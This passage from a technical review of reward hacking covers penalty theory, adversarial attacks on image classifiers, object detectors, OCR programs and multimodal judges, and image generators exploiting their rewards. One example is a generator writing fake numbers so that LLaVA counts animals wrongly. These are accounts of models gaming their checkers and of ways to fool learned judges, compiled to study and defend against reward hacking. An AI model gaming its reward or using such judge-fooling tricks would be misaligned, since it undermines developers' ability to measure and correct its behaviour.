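The growth calculation shows how weak such a penalty can be. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward / coefficient), so a coefficient of 1/9 is equivalent to nine steps of the calculation. The coefficient of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* is equivalent to 25 steps, enough for an exploit that starts at one in 500 million to reach parity. This is only a rough guide because GRPO rescales its scores.

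Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a case in which no penalty strength is safe. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the score as true reward plus error and ask how often the starting policy's outputs have very large errors. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows.

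Suppose the chance of an error above *t* is 1/*t*³, so one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand raises its average score by at least 1, yet its KL divergence from the starting policy is only 0.013. With errors above a million, produced one time in a million, the same gain requires a divergence of about 0.00003. If the tail were light, with a chance of *e*^−*t* instead, producing errors above 1,000 one time in a thousand would require a divergence of 0.99, and getting the same gain from larger, rarer errors would not reduce it.

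When the checker's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies score arbitrarily high with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, yet their true reward is no better than the starting policy's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided the true reward has no upper bound.

Checkers with a bounded score, such as pass-or-fail rules and detectors that score from 0 to 1, cannot cause this catastrophe, although ordinary exploits can still grow under them. Simulated speeds and energies often have no such bound. The energy model that favoured placing all carbon atoms at one point is the kind of checker that could cause the catastrophe, but the theorem applies only if the starting policy's outputs already have heavy-tailed scores. Capping the score would prevent the catastrophe but can distort the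 goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system that would stop distinguishing large losses from enormous ones.

Their tests of two open reward models for text found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring of these strings 1% of the time would have a divergence of more than 13 and a gain of less than 0.03.

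The assumption of independence is harder to defend. If errors were light-tailed and independent of quality, Gao and colleagues' curve should not have turned downward. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that outputs with large errors also tend to be bad.

### How far a correlated proxy can be trusted

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how people choose a proxy. A traffic engineer might reward self-driving cars for the average speed of all vehicles because, with ordinary drivers, higher speeds correlate with shorter journey times. In a simulation, the trained cars blocked a motorway's on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the motorway but kept the vehicles on the ramps from ever reaching their destinations.

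Their definition requires a proxy to have a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the behaviour of a base policy, here ordinary driving. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Unlike the definition of Skalse and colleagues, this one excludes proxies that lacked a positive correlation with the true reward to begin with, and it ignores a small loss of true reward during optimisation if the policy still ends up better than the base policy.

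It also leads to a guarantee. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average ratio of new to old probability over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. It grows much faster than KL divergence when previously rare behaviour becomes common. If an exploit goes from 1 in 1,000 outputs to half of them, the KL divergence is 2.8 and χ² is 249. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the average score would have to rise by 6.9 standard deviations before the bound ruled out a loss. If scores start at an average of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a perfect 1.0 is only four standard deviations higher, so the bound correctly gives no assurance.

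Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a penalty and tested it in five settings, including traffic, insulin dosing and a language model. Without a penalty, the true reward fell below the base policy's in all five. In the insulin task, the usual KL penalty on individual actions gave no improvement over the base policy, because small reductions in dose add up to dangerous glucose levels. A χ² penalty on the situations and actions the policy reaches over time cut the loss by about a third. For the language model, which answers in a single step, the χ² penalty was only slightly better than the KL penalty, scoring 16.94 against 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy.

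These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, and picking the best required the true reward. Using the bound also requires measuring *r* on outputs whose true reward is known. The bound gives no protection against behaviour that the base policy never showed, because χ² is then infinite.

### Why average accuracy reveals little

Error rates do determine the outcome in one case, when errors fall at random. Rad and colleagues show that the outcome then depends on *J*, the factor mentioned earlier, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. If *J* is above zero, wrong outputs die out and errors only slow the process, but if it is below zero, wrong outputs take over. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* supports the prediction for *J* above zero, using naturally faulty code tests. *J* was well above zero in these tests, and wrongly accepted programs did not become more common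 in any of three model families.

Exploits, however, are not random errors. Suppose the exploit in the growth calculation is the checker's only mistake. The checker is then initially 99.9% accurate, and a test on 1,000 ordinary outputs has a 37% chance of missing the exploit. After nine steps, the same checker is wrong about 57% of outputs. Its accuracy was an average over ordinary outputs, and training replaced those with outputs that it scores too highly. Scores that are too low do less damage because training moves the policy away from the outputs that receive them. This is the reasoning behind checks that can only lower a score, one of the repairs discussed later.

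A checker with a lower error rate can even produce a less accurate model. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that accepted any number within a certain distance of the correct answer. When they removed the half of this range on one side of the correct answer, fewer wrong answers passed at the start, but the trained models ended up less accurate. The one-sided range probably trained them to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate.

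A checker can be right on average at every level of quality and still fail when outputs are selected for high scores. Kwa and colleagues give an example where true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The checker scores very good and very bad outputs perfectly, but its scores for middling outputs include an error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. An output that scores 10 is far more likely to be a middling one with a large positive error than an exceptional one. As the required score rises, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to that of unselected ones.

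A checker's accuracy still partly predicts how well training will go. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which judges with at most 81% accuracy made a policy worse and judges with at least 92% improved it. But they also cite an answer checker that was far more accurate than its rival and improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Another example they cite is a reward model that resisted attacks but was still exploited during training. They recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Selection error, the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two outputs, is closer than accuracy to what training uses, and some of the controlled experiments below measure it.

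## Attacks on fixed checkers with adversarial images and malformed text

Researchers can also study a checker's errors without training a policy, by searching for inputs that the checker misjudges. When the checker is a learned model, inputs found this way are called *adversarial examples*. Security researchers have attacked image classifiers, object detectors and OCR programs this way for more than a decade.

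Many attacks try to make a checker give any wrong answer, but a system in training is usually rewarded when the checker gives a particular one, such as a report that the picture contains a bird. The most relevant attacks therefore make a checker report something that isn't there.

### Following the gradient or using only scores

An attacker with a copy of the checker can compute its gradient, which gives the effect on the score of making each pixel slightly brighter. The simplest attack changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

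*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(gradient)

A stronger version takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

Tiny changes to an image can raise a checker's score a lot because there are so many of them. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose that taking any one of them from zero to full brightness changes the score by 0.001, upwards for some and downwards for others. Changing every value by 8/255 of the brightness range, in whichever direction raises the score, then adds 4.7 in total. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.012. Real checkers are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in a similar way.

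An attacker without a copy can estimate the gradient from scores alone. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, add a random pattern *u* to an image and record the score *L*, then subtract the same pattern and record the score again. With *q* patterns and a step size *h*, the estimate is

*g* = (1/*q*) Σ *u*ᵢ · [*L*(*x* + *hu*ᵢ) − *L*(*x* − *hu*ᵢ)] / 2*h*

The average gives positive weight to patterns that raise the score and negative weight to those that lower it, so it points roughly toward higher scores. Evolutionary search is cruder and keeps the random changes that raise the score.

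Reinforcement learning resembles these query attacks because it also tries variations, receives only their scores and moves towards the better ones. But a query attack edits the pixels of one image, while reinforcement learning adjusts a policy that produces images. Reinforcement learning can therefore find only images that the policy can make, and each update from one prompt also affects the outputs for others.

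### Unrecognisable images that classifiers accept

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, ran an evolutionary search against AlexNet, an image classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The search stored the best image found so far for each class, randomly altered stored images, and replaced a stored image whenever AlexNet assigned a new one higher confidence for that class.

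The team represented images in two ways. In the first, images started as random noise and each colour value could change separately. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across classes was 22%, although images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. In the second, a small network computed each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88%, similar to that for natural photographs.

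Most of the patterned images were unrecognisable, but many contained a fragment of the right object. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had orange and the blue of water. Repeating a fragment often raised the classifier's confidence a little further.

The team had hoped for recognisable pictures. Users of the website Picbreeder had made such pictures with the same kind of pattern network by choosing which images to breed, so the search could have produced them too, but the classifier's score didn't require them. The experiment is therefore a case of accidental exploitation as well as an attack.

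The team's leading explanation is that a classifier learns only the features that distinguish its classes from one another. Red stitching distinguishes baseballs from the other 999 classes, and the training set has no images of stitching alone labeled as something other than a baseball. Because the classifier divides all possible images among its classes, the set of images it labels as baseballs can be far larger than the set of photographs of baseballs.

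The search still found images for 231 of the 1,000 classes that received at least 90% average confidence from three classifiers with different designs. Retraining AlexNet with 9,000 of the fooling images in a class of their own cut the median confidence in a new search from 88% to 12%. However, the retrained classifier also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the new class, so it had partly learned to spot the drawing style. For a classifier of handwritten digits, 15 rounds of retraining gave no protection.

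### Making a detector report an absent object

An object detector locates objects and classifies them. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each, 1,805 in all. For each box, it outputs a confidence that the box contains an object and a probability for each class. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018), the detector kept a box if its confidence multiplied by a class probability was at least 0.1.

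Their *creation attack* designs a sticker that makes the detector report a stop sign where there is none. The search first raises a box's confidence above 0.2, then raises the probability of "stop sign" in that box. Once this probability passes 50%, the product of the two numbers passes 0.1 and the detector reports a sign. The team stuck several printed copies on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video.

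The team's attacks that hid a real stop sign worked in about 85% of frames indoors, more often than the creation attack, even though creation needs only one false box in 1,805. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team spent much less time on the creation attack and called its results preliminary.

Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) later found the same order in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*. They built a mock shop shelf with a camera and tested printed patches on YOLO v5, a newer detector that they had trained to recognise snacks and fruit.

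| Attack | Success with snacks | Success with fruit |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a real product | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Create an absent product | 24.0% | 44.6% |
| Turn one product into another | 10.1% | 10.2% |

Hiding an object from a detector is probably easier than making it detect one that isn't there, because hiding only requires disrupting the evidence for the object, while creating a false detection requires supplying evidence for a particular class. This favours developers who reward detections, since a model would have to create false ones to exploit the reward. The advantage disappears if the reward also depends on something not being detected, as when a prompt asks for exactly three apples or a safety filter looks for forbidden content.

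The averages hide large differences between classes. In digital tests, where the researchers inserted patches directly into image files, creation succeeded up to 79% of the time for one snack and 100% for one fruit. On the physical shelf, it never worked for some classes. Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design, was weak on similar classes, which suggests the weakness comes partly from the products or the training pictures. A detector used as a reward could therefore be reliable for most prompts but easy to exploit for a few.

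Creation patches hardly transferred between detectors. Patches designed against Faster R-CNN made YOLO v5 report the absent snack about 1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random noise. A second detector kept out of the reward could therefore expose many such exploits. Adding it to the reward is less safe, because the system would then be searching for outputs that fool both detectors, as Nguyen and colleagues' search did with three classifiers.

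Patches that started out grey or random drifted towards the colours of the target product during the search. Like the baseball stitching, this suggests that successful creation attacks often use real features of the object.

Success rates also depend on what counts as a detection. *DisPatch* (2025) uses a common test set of photographed patches, in which an attack succeeds if a false box has a confidence above 0.3 and overlaps the patch by at least a tenth of their combined area. A reward that used a higher threshold or checked the size of the box would be harder to satisfy. In Na and colleagues' tests, patches placed on the background produced boxes no larger than the patch.

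The detectors in these experiments recognise a fixed list of classes, whereas Grounding DINO searches for whatever a phrase describes, so the success rates may not apply to it.

### Text that OCR programs misread

Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, used the gradient to make Tesseract, a widely used OCR program, read words as their opposites. They chose 120 pairs of antonyms that differ by only a few letters, such as "ascend" and "descend", and printed the words in 16 fonts. Their search minimised

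*c* · (error in reading the target word) + (squared change to the image)

where *c* balances the two aims. The attack succeeded for more than 90% of the words in 13 fonts, and for 79% in the worst case. People could still read the original word. In one email, two altered words made an announcement of a troop increase come out as a decrease.

Pasting in altered pictures of single letters did not work as an attack, because Tesseract reads a whole line at once. If the search changed an image too much, Tesseract returned no text at all. Few attacks could survive printing and scanning, because surviving them requires larger changes to the image.

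A policy rewarded for rendering a word correctly needs a different exploit than these attackers did. It gains reward if slightly wrong letters still pass as the requested word. Song and Shmatikov's pairs come close to this case because the word in the image differs so little from the word the checker reads.

Two attacks from 2026 suggest that making an OCR program misread a page is still easier than making it output chosen text. Sun and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-OCR, which uses a language model to convert a whole page to text. They scored the similarity between the program's output and its original reading from 0 to 1, much as an OCR checker might assign a reward. They tried to push this score down to 0.05 with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. None of the nine test pages reached that target, and attempts to make the program output chosen text also failed. On a separate demonstration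 page, the program repeated itself, which lengthened the output from 7,775 to 27,411 characters, and the similarity fell to 0.057.

This is weak evidence that DeepSeek-OCR is safe as a reward. The attack used at most 181 scores per page, and a GRPO run with groups of 64 outputs collects more than that from three prompts. The program also received each page as a compressed image file, and compression can erase the small test patterns that the estimate relies on.

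*AIRRI* (2026) tests ways to display text so that people can read it but machines cannot. Its strongest attack raised the share of misread words above 70% for three OCR programs, including Tesseract. Each colour value could change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, far more than in the DeepSeek-OCR tests. The attack did not control what the programs read instead, so it would not earn a reward that depends on their reading a particular text.

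### Written words and judges of generated pictures

Some exploits of image checkers need no search over pixels. CLIP models convert pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting description have similar lists. CLIPScore uses this similarity to measure automatically whether a picture matches its prompt. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues found in 2021 that a handwritten label on an object could make CLIP classify the object as whatever the label named.

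For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of hundreds of kinds of objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words on them. They tested 99 CLIP-style models, each of which had to choose between the object's name and the written word. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower than on the same photographs with the words covered. One of OpenAI's CLIP models fell from 99.2% to 33.9%, so it chose the written word about two times in three.

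Models with the same design scored between 68% and 92% on the attacked photographs, depending on their training data. Large chat models lost fewer points. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8 and GPT-4o lost 3. Newer models have since replaced both.

GPT-4o did worse at rating pictures than at the easier task of choosing between two names. Developers use vision-language models to score how well a generated picture follows its prompt, sometimes as a training reward. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 500 pictures, altered them without changing what they depicted, and had eight models score them again. Writing the whole prompt across pictures of indoor scenes raised GPT-4o's average score from 1.14 to 1.64, and drawing boxes around the main objects raised it to 2.05. These increases, 44% and 80%, look larger as percentages because the starting scores were low. GPT-4.1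 was more resistant, and its scores rose by 6% and 13%.

GPT-4.1 was more susceptible to drawn boxes than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, so larger models were not reliably safer. Telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial changes barely helped, reducing the effect of the written prompt from 5.8% to 5.3%. The alterations also worked when the model compared two pictures instead of rating one. In four of the five categories, a set of pictures that had won no more than half of its comparisons became the winner after it was altered.

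Attackers can also fool judges of this kind by altering an image's pixels. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, tested three ways of scoring a picture. The judge either gave the probability that it would answer "yes" when asked whether the picture shows the prompt, answered many small questions whose results were combined, or wrote out a rating. Imperceptible pixel changes inflated the scores under all three methods.

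Their own attack exploits what the methods have in common. It raises the probability that the model answers "yes" to simple questions about the picture, and moves the model's internal representation towards that of pictures with high scores. The resulting images also fooled judges that used other scoring methods. The same model answers every question, so splitting a judgement into many questions does not make the answers independent.

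An attack on one system can also work on others that share a component with it. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) attacks only the vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the language model, so the same image can be used against any system with that encoder. A developer who combines several judges should therefore check whether any of them share an encoder.

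*Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes a 2022 attack on programs that rate image quality. The attack computes a single layer of faint noise that can raise an image's score regardless of its content. This kind of error is worrying in a reward, because a policy would have to learn only one pattern to raise its reward on every prompt.

### Malformed tool calls

Attacks on rule checkers require no gradients, because an attacker can often list the ways an output might be wrong. Ray did this for checkers of JSON tool calls, using a fuzzer, a program that generates many faulty inputs. The calls were requests to schedule an event, send an email or run a search. Ray made them wrong in eight ways, such as naming the wrong tool, giving a wrong value or repeating a field.

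The checker with planted bugs confirmed only that the required fields were present. Over ten runs with 500 wrong requests each, it accepted an average of 86.9% of them. Ray then added checks one at a time.

| Check added | Wrong requests accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| Tool name is right | 374 |
| Values are right | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No repeated fields | 62 |
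| Nothing but the request itself | 0 |

The counts are almost exactly 7/8, 6/8, 3/8, 2/8 and 1/8 of 500. Since there were eight kinds of faulty request, each check probably removed every request of one or more kinds. The counts therefore mostly reflect which faults Ray chose to include and don't estimate how many of a real model's mistakes would pass.

The fall from 437 to 62 acceptances also overstates how much safer the checker became, because a policy needs only one kind of wrong request that always passes. At 62 acceptances, the checker still passed one such kind, a request buried in other text, which the receiving software might be unable to run. A policy could earn full marks with this exploit until the last check blocked it.

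Searching with feedback finds such gaps quickly. Ray's template search found an exploit within four attempts in all 100 trials, and usually within two. Ray also ran a very simple form of reinforcement learning that adjusted one number for each answer template. When the buggy checker supplied the reward, the average reward reached 1.0, but the strict checker accepted only 18% of the answers, compared with 92% when the strict checker supplied the reward.

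Besides the planted bugs, these results are limited by the strict checker. It served as the ground truth in the learning test, but its perfect record covers only the generated cases. All 500 JSON requests in each run were faulty, so the test could not show whether the strict checker also rejects valid ones. Ray ran one existing program, *jsonschema*, on 80 of the faulty requests. It accepted none, but it couldn't parse any of them, so the result doesn't show how it treats well-formed requests with wrong contents.

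### Whether attacks predict exploits in training

A successful attack proves that an exploit exists, but a policy may never find it. Faint pixel patterns are the least likely to be found. In the calculation at the start of this section, random noise moved the score by 0.012 and the best pattern of the same size moved it by 4.7, so an image generator would practically never produce that pattern by chance. A KL penalty makes exploits even harder to find because it discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. In Kwa and colleagues' search for high-scoring strings, described above, a language model would have had to move very far from that point to gain almost nothing.

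On the other hand, training makes far more attempts than most attackers do. With 32 prompts per step, 64 outputs per prompt and 1,000 steps, a run collects about two million scores, compared with 181 in the attack on DeepSeek-OCR. Training can also build an exploit gradually. If a faint version of a pattern scores slightly better, training can strengthen it, much as the evolutionary search did with AlexNet.

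The AlexNet experiment also suggests that image-making systems tend to find the exploits that their way of drawing makes easy. The search did much better when it could draw regular patterns than when it had to set each colour value separately, even though the second method can represent any image. For a modern image generator, the easy exploits are probably written words, repeated parts of objects and patches of the right colour, all of which it already produces. If the judge gives the reward, written prompts like those of Hwang and colleagues are therefore a more plausible exploit than invisible noise. Image generators have exploited their rewards in training, as the next section describes.

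Text attacks may predict how trained systems will exploit checkers better than image attacks do, because a language model can easily write a request with a repeated field or a wrong date. Learned judges of text have stranger weaknesses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) found answers that fooled three leading reward models, whose weaknesses differed. One, based on Llama-Nemotron 70B, could give high scores to long answers with gibberish in the middle. The paper also describes retraining reward models on such answers, a fix discussed later.

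A failed attack is less informative than a successful one. For example, Gupta and Joshi's survey includes a reward model that resisted attacks but was still exploited during training. An attacker who edits pixels freely may also miss the exploits that a generator would find first. A better test before training would search the generator's own outputs for exploits, using only the checker's scores and about as many scores as the training run will collect.

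## Image training runs scored by object detectors and text readers

Developers reward image generators with object detectors and OCR programs, and use similar scores to train models that read images.

### How a detector or a text reader computes a reward

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model that generates pictures from text. The model starts with random noise and turns it into a picture in a series of steps. Normally the starting noise determines every later step, but GRPO requires the model to make random choices with known probabilities. *Flow-GRPO* therefore added a little fresh noise at each step and adjusted the step so that the model still produced the same range of pictures overall.

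One of their rewards comes from GenEval, a benchmark whose scoring program runs an object detector. The program counts the boxes that the detector draws, checks the objects' colours and compares their positions. When a prompt asks for a certain number of objects, the reward is

*r* = 1 − |number found − number requested| / number requested

If the prompt asks for four giraffes and the detector finds five, the reward is 0.75. If a group of four pictures has four, five, five and two giraffes, the rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5, so GRPO's advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. For prompts about colour or position, part of the reward is for the right number of objects and the rest is for the right colour or position.

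The other reward scores written text. Each prompt asks for a sign with a certain phrase on it, and an OCR program reads the finished picture. The edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the text it reads into the requested phrase. The reward is

*r* = max(1 − edit distance / length of requested phrase, 0)

"Fresh Bread" has 11 characters, including the space. If the program reads "Fresh Bred", one letter is missing and the reward is 0.91. If the sign repeats the whole phrase, the program reads 12 extra characters and the reward is zero.

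Neither formula measures the rest of the picture. A giraffe with six legs still counts as one giraffe, and a crooked letter doesn't lower the score if the OCR program recognises it.

### The same score with and without good pictures

Training raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95 and the text score from 0.59 to 0.92. The prompts were new, but the same programs that supplied the reward computed both scores. To look for reward hacking, Liu and colleagues also generated pictures for a separate set of general prompts and scored them with learned models that had no part in these rewards. DeQA rates technical image quality, Aesthetic Score predicts visual appeal, and ImageReward predicts which pictures people prefer.

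| Training | Score from the reward program | DeQA | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 (objects), 0.59 (text) | 4.07 | 5.39 | 0.87 |
| Detector reward, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.93 | 0.44 |
| Detector reward, KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 5.25 | 1.03 |
| OCR reward, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 5.13 | 0.58 |
| OCR reward, KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.95 |

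The two models trained on the detector reward have the same GenEval score, but one makes much worse pictures, and the reward doesn't show the difference.

A high-scoring picture can be bad because it lacks a quality the checker doesn't measure, or because the checker misjudged the property it does measure. A flawless checker would prevent only the second problem. If the prompt asks for four giraffes, a flawless counter would still accept a blurred picture of four, but it would reject a picture of three that an ordinary detector counts as four. Developers can address blur by adding a second measurement, but they need a more accurate checker to fix miscounts. The falling scores in the table mostly look like a loss of unmeasured quality, although they don't rule out miscounts by the detector.

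Liu and colleagues say explicitly that the KL penalty did more in their runs than act as a form of early stopping, which was its only effect in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. With a well-chosen coefficient, the model took longer to train but reached the same reward as without the penalty and kept its picture quality. The different rewards in the two studies may explain this. Many policies can draw four countable giraffes, including some close to the starting model, which the penalty favours. Gao and colleagues instead used a learned reward that could keep rising as the text got worse.

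The gains in counting and placing objects also seem real. The model improved from 0.64 to 0.90 on kinds of objects absent from its training prompts. After training on prompts with two to four objects, it improved from 0.13 to 0.48 on prompts with five or six. On a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, its score for two-dimensional positions rose from 0.285 to 0.545.

Liu and colleagues found very little reward hacking, though it still happened occasionally for certain prompts. They also trained the model on PickScore, a learned predictor of human preferences. Without a KL penalty, image quality held up, but the pictures converged on one style, and different starting noise gave almost the same picture. The reward was computed for one picture at a time, so it could not measure this loss of variety.

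Later work has not always kept the penalty. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) leaves it out of most experiments because the penalty slows training. Researchers also still compare methods by the reward programs' scores. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a best GenEval score of 0.97 after 3,800 training steps, compared with 0.95 after 5,600 steps for Flow-GRPO. Flow-GRPO's two detector-trained models would tie in a ranking based only on this score.

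### Deformed pictures under every reward

Hong and colleagues studied the unmeasured qualities more closely. They trained Janus-Pro, a model that can both interpret and generate pictures, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each run lasted about 3,000 steps and used one of four rewards:

- Grounding DINO, the object detector
- HPS, a model trained to predict which pictures people prefer
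- a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt
- HPS and Grounding DINO together

Eight scores were tracked during training, including the rewards themselves. Training on the detector or the alignment model raised that model's own score, while scores for human preference, visual appeal and technical quality fell. Training on HPS raised the scores for preference and appeal, but the pictures matched their prompts less well, and most scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains. Three broader measures, including one meant to cover both quality and alignment, did not rise consistently under any reward.

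The pictures changed in ways that fit the rewards. Models trained on the detector or the alignment model made simpler scenes with the requested objects in the centre, and the pictures became less varied and less realistic. This makes sense for a detector reward, since a large object against a plain background is easy to detect and a detailed background doesn't raise the score. Models trained on HPS made pictures with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, and these remained when the team added the detector.

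Under all four rewards, the models also drew things that could not exist. Hong and colleagues show warped tennis rackets, animals with duplicated limbs, objects with overlapping outlines, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

The two pictures of a bird above scissors come from the team's 202 pairs of pictures, each with one undeformed and one deformed picture. The pairs show whether the rewards reflect such faults.

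| Checker | Sound picture scored higher | Tie | Deformed picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| Alignment model | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |

With ties counted as half an error, the detector has a selection error of 0.42, not much better than the 0.5 of a coin toss. Almost all of this error comes from ties. When the detector gave the two pictures different scores, the sound one scored higher in 46 of 59 cases, perhaps because a badly deformed object is sometimes unrecognisable. HPS has a similar selection error, 0.47, but it never ties. Instead, it gives the deformed picture the higher score almost as often as the sound one. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", the detector gave both pictures 0.9, while HPS and the alignment model both scored the deformed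 picture higher.

The detector mostly does not measure deformity. HPS, however, is supposed to predict which picture people would prefer, and most people would presumably prefer one without deformities, so its failure to penalize them is closer to a measurement error.

It is less clear that training on the detector made deformities more common. Hong and colleagues tested the finished models on WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o rates the pictures. After training on the detector alone, the smaller model's realism score rose from 0.355 to 0.410, while the larger model's fell from 0.547 to 0.517. The team's own measure of deformity showed no meaningful improvement in any run. This evidence suggests that the detector reward mainly left existing deformities in place. The larger model's small decline is the only sign in these realism scores that the training added to them.

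### A second score for deformities

Hong and colleagues then built a checker for what the others had missed. Their *ArtifactReward* asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both pictures and text, whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is

*P*(no) / (*P*(yes) + *P*(no))

where *P* is the probability the model assigns to each answer. A picture therefore scores close to 1 if the model is confident that it has no artifacts.

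The team searched for a better question to ask the model instead of retraining it. They started with a one-line question and about 200 example pictures. In each round, a language model looked at pictures that had been misjudged using the current question, suggested why, and rewrote the question. The search kept the versions that best separated deformed pictures from sound ones. One resulting question lists irregular lighting, odd object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

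On the 202 pairs, ArtifactReward gave the sound picture the higher score 161 times, tied twice and was wrong 39 times. This result is too favourable if some of these pairs were also used to tune the question. The training runs in which the team added the score to the rewards are a better test. The table gives WISE realism scores for both sizes of Janus-Pro.

| Training reward | 1B, alone | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B, alone | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
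|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| Alignment model | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |

Realism rose in all eight comparisons. It also rose when the team added ArtifactReward to a mixture of four rewards from earlier work, so even that broad mixture had left realism largely unmeasured. GPT-4o gave no reward in training, so it counts as an independent judge in this report's sense, but it is still a model and may miss some of the same flaws as Qwen.

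Other measures changed less. In the smaller model trained on the detector, the score for matching the prompt rose from 0.291 to 0.315. The HPS-trained model's aesthetic score fell from 0.612 to 0.547 as the colours became less intense. On a second benchmark, with two fine-tuned judges, most gains were small, and Hong and colleagues report a few slight losses for the larger model. For example, its score for matching the prompt fell from 0.557 to 0.552 when it was trained on the detector.

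ArtifactReward is also a learned checker, and it misjudged nearly a fifth of the pairs. It helped over about 3,000 steps in these runs, but a policy trained for longer might learn to produce the deformities that ArtifactReward misses.

### Written numbers in place of the right number of animals

In an earlier experiment, a policy clearly exploited a checker's mistake. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded Stable Diffusion, an image generator, for following its prompts. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, described each generated picture in a sentence. A second program, BERTScore, measured how much of the prompt's meaning the description contained, and this score was the reward.

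For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to add text resembling the requested number to the picture. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA took the text as evidence of the number, much as the CLIP models in the previous section classified images by the word on a sticky note rather than the object beside it. The generator learned this without being shown the attack, because it could already draw letter-like shapes, and those that LLaVA read as the right number raised the reward.

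A model that described images without error would have reported eight turtles, so this exploit depends on a measurement error by the checker. GenEval's formula would probably have resisted the exploit, because a detector that found eight turtles when the prompt asked for six would have given a reward of 0.67 regardless of the caption.

Another reward in the same work increased with the picture's file size after JPEG compression, which a program can measure exactly. Fine, irregular detail compresses poorly, so the generator eventually stopped depicting its subjects and produced noise. The researchers had chosen file size as a convenient test of their training method, not as a measure of picture quality. The result shows that a policy can ruin a picture even when the checker measures correctly.

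Some changes are harder to classify. In the runs with LLaVA, nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons. Black and colleagues suggest this may have happened either because animals doing human activities, such as riding bicycles, appear more often in cartoons than in photographs, or because LLaVA recognises simple drawings more easily. The change would be a harmless side effect under the first explanation and a response to a bias in the checker under the second.

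The team used no KL penalty. Instead, they manually chose the last saved version of each model before its pictures began to deteriorate. This works when a person can see the damage, but it relies on human judgement.

### Surplus boxes from a model that detects objects

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models that read images. The model produces text or coordinates, and a program compares them with a reference. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to detect objects. Each prompt listed some objects that were in the picture and one to three that were not, and the model had to output a labelled box for every listed object it found.

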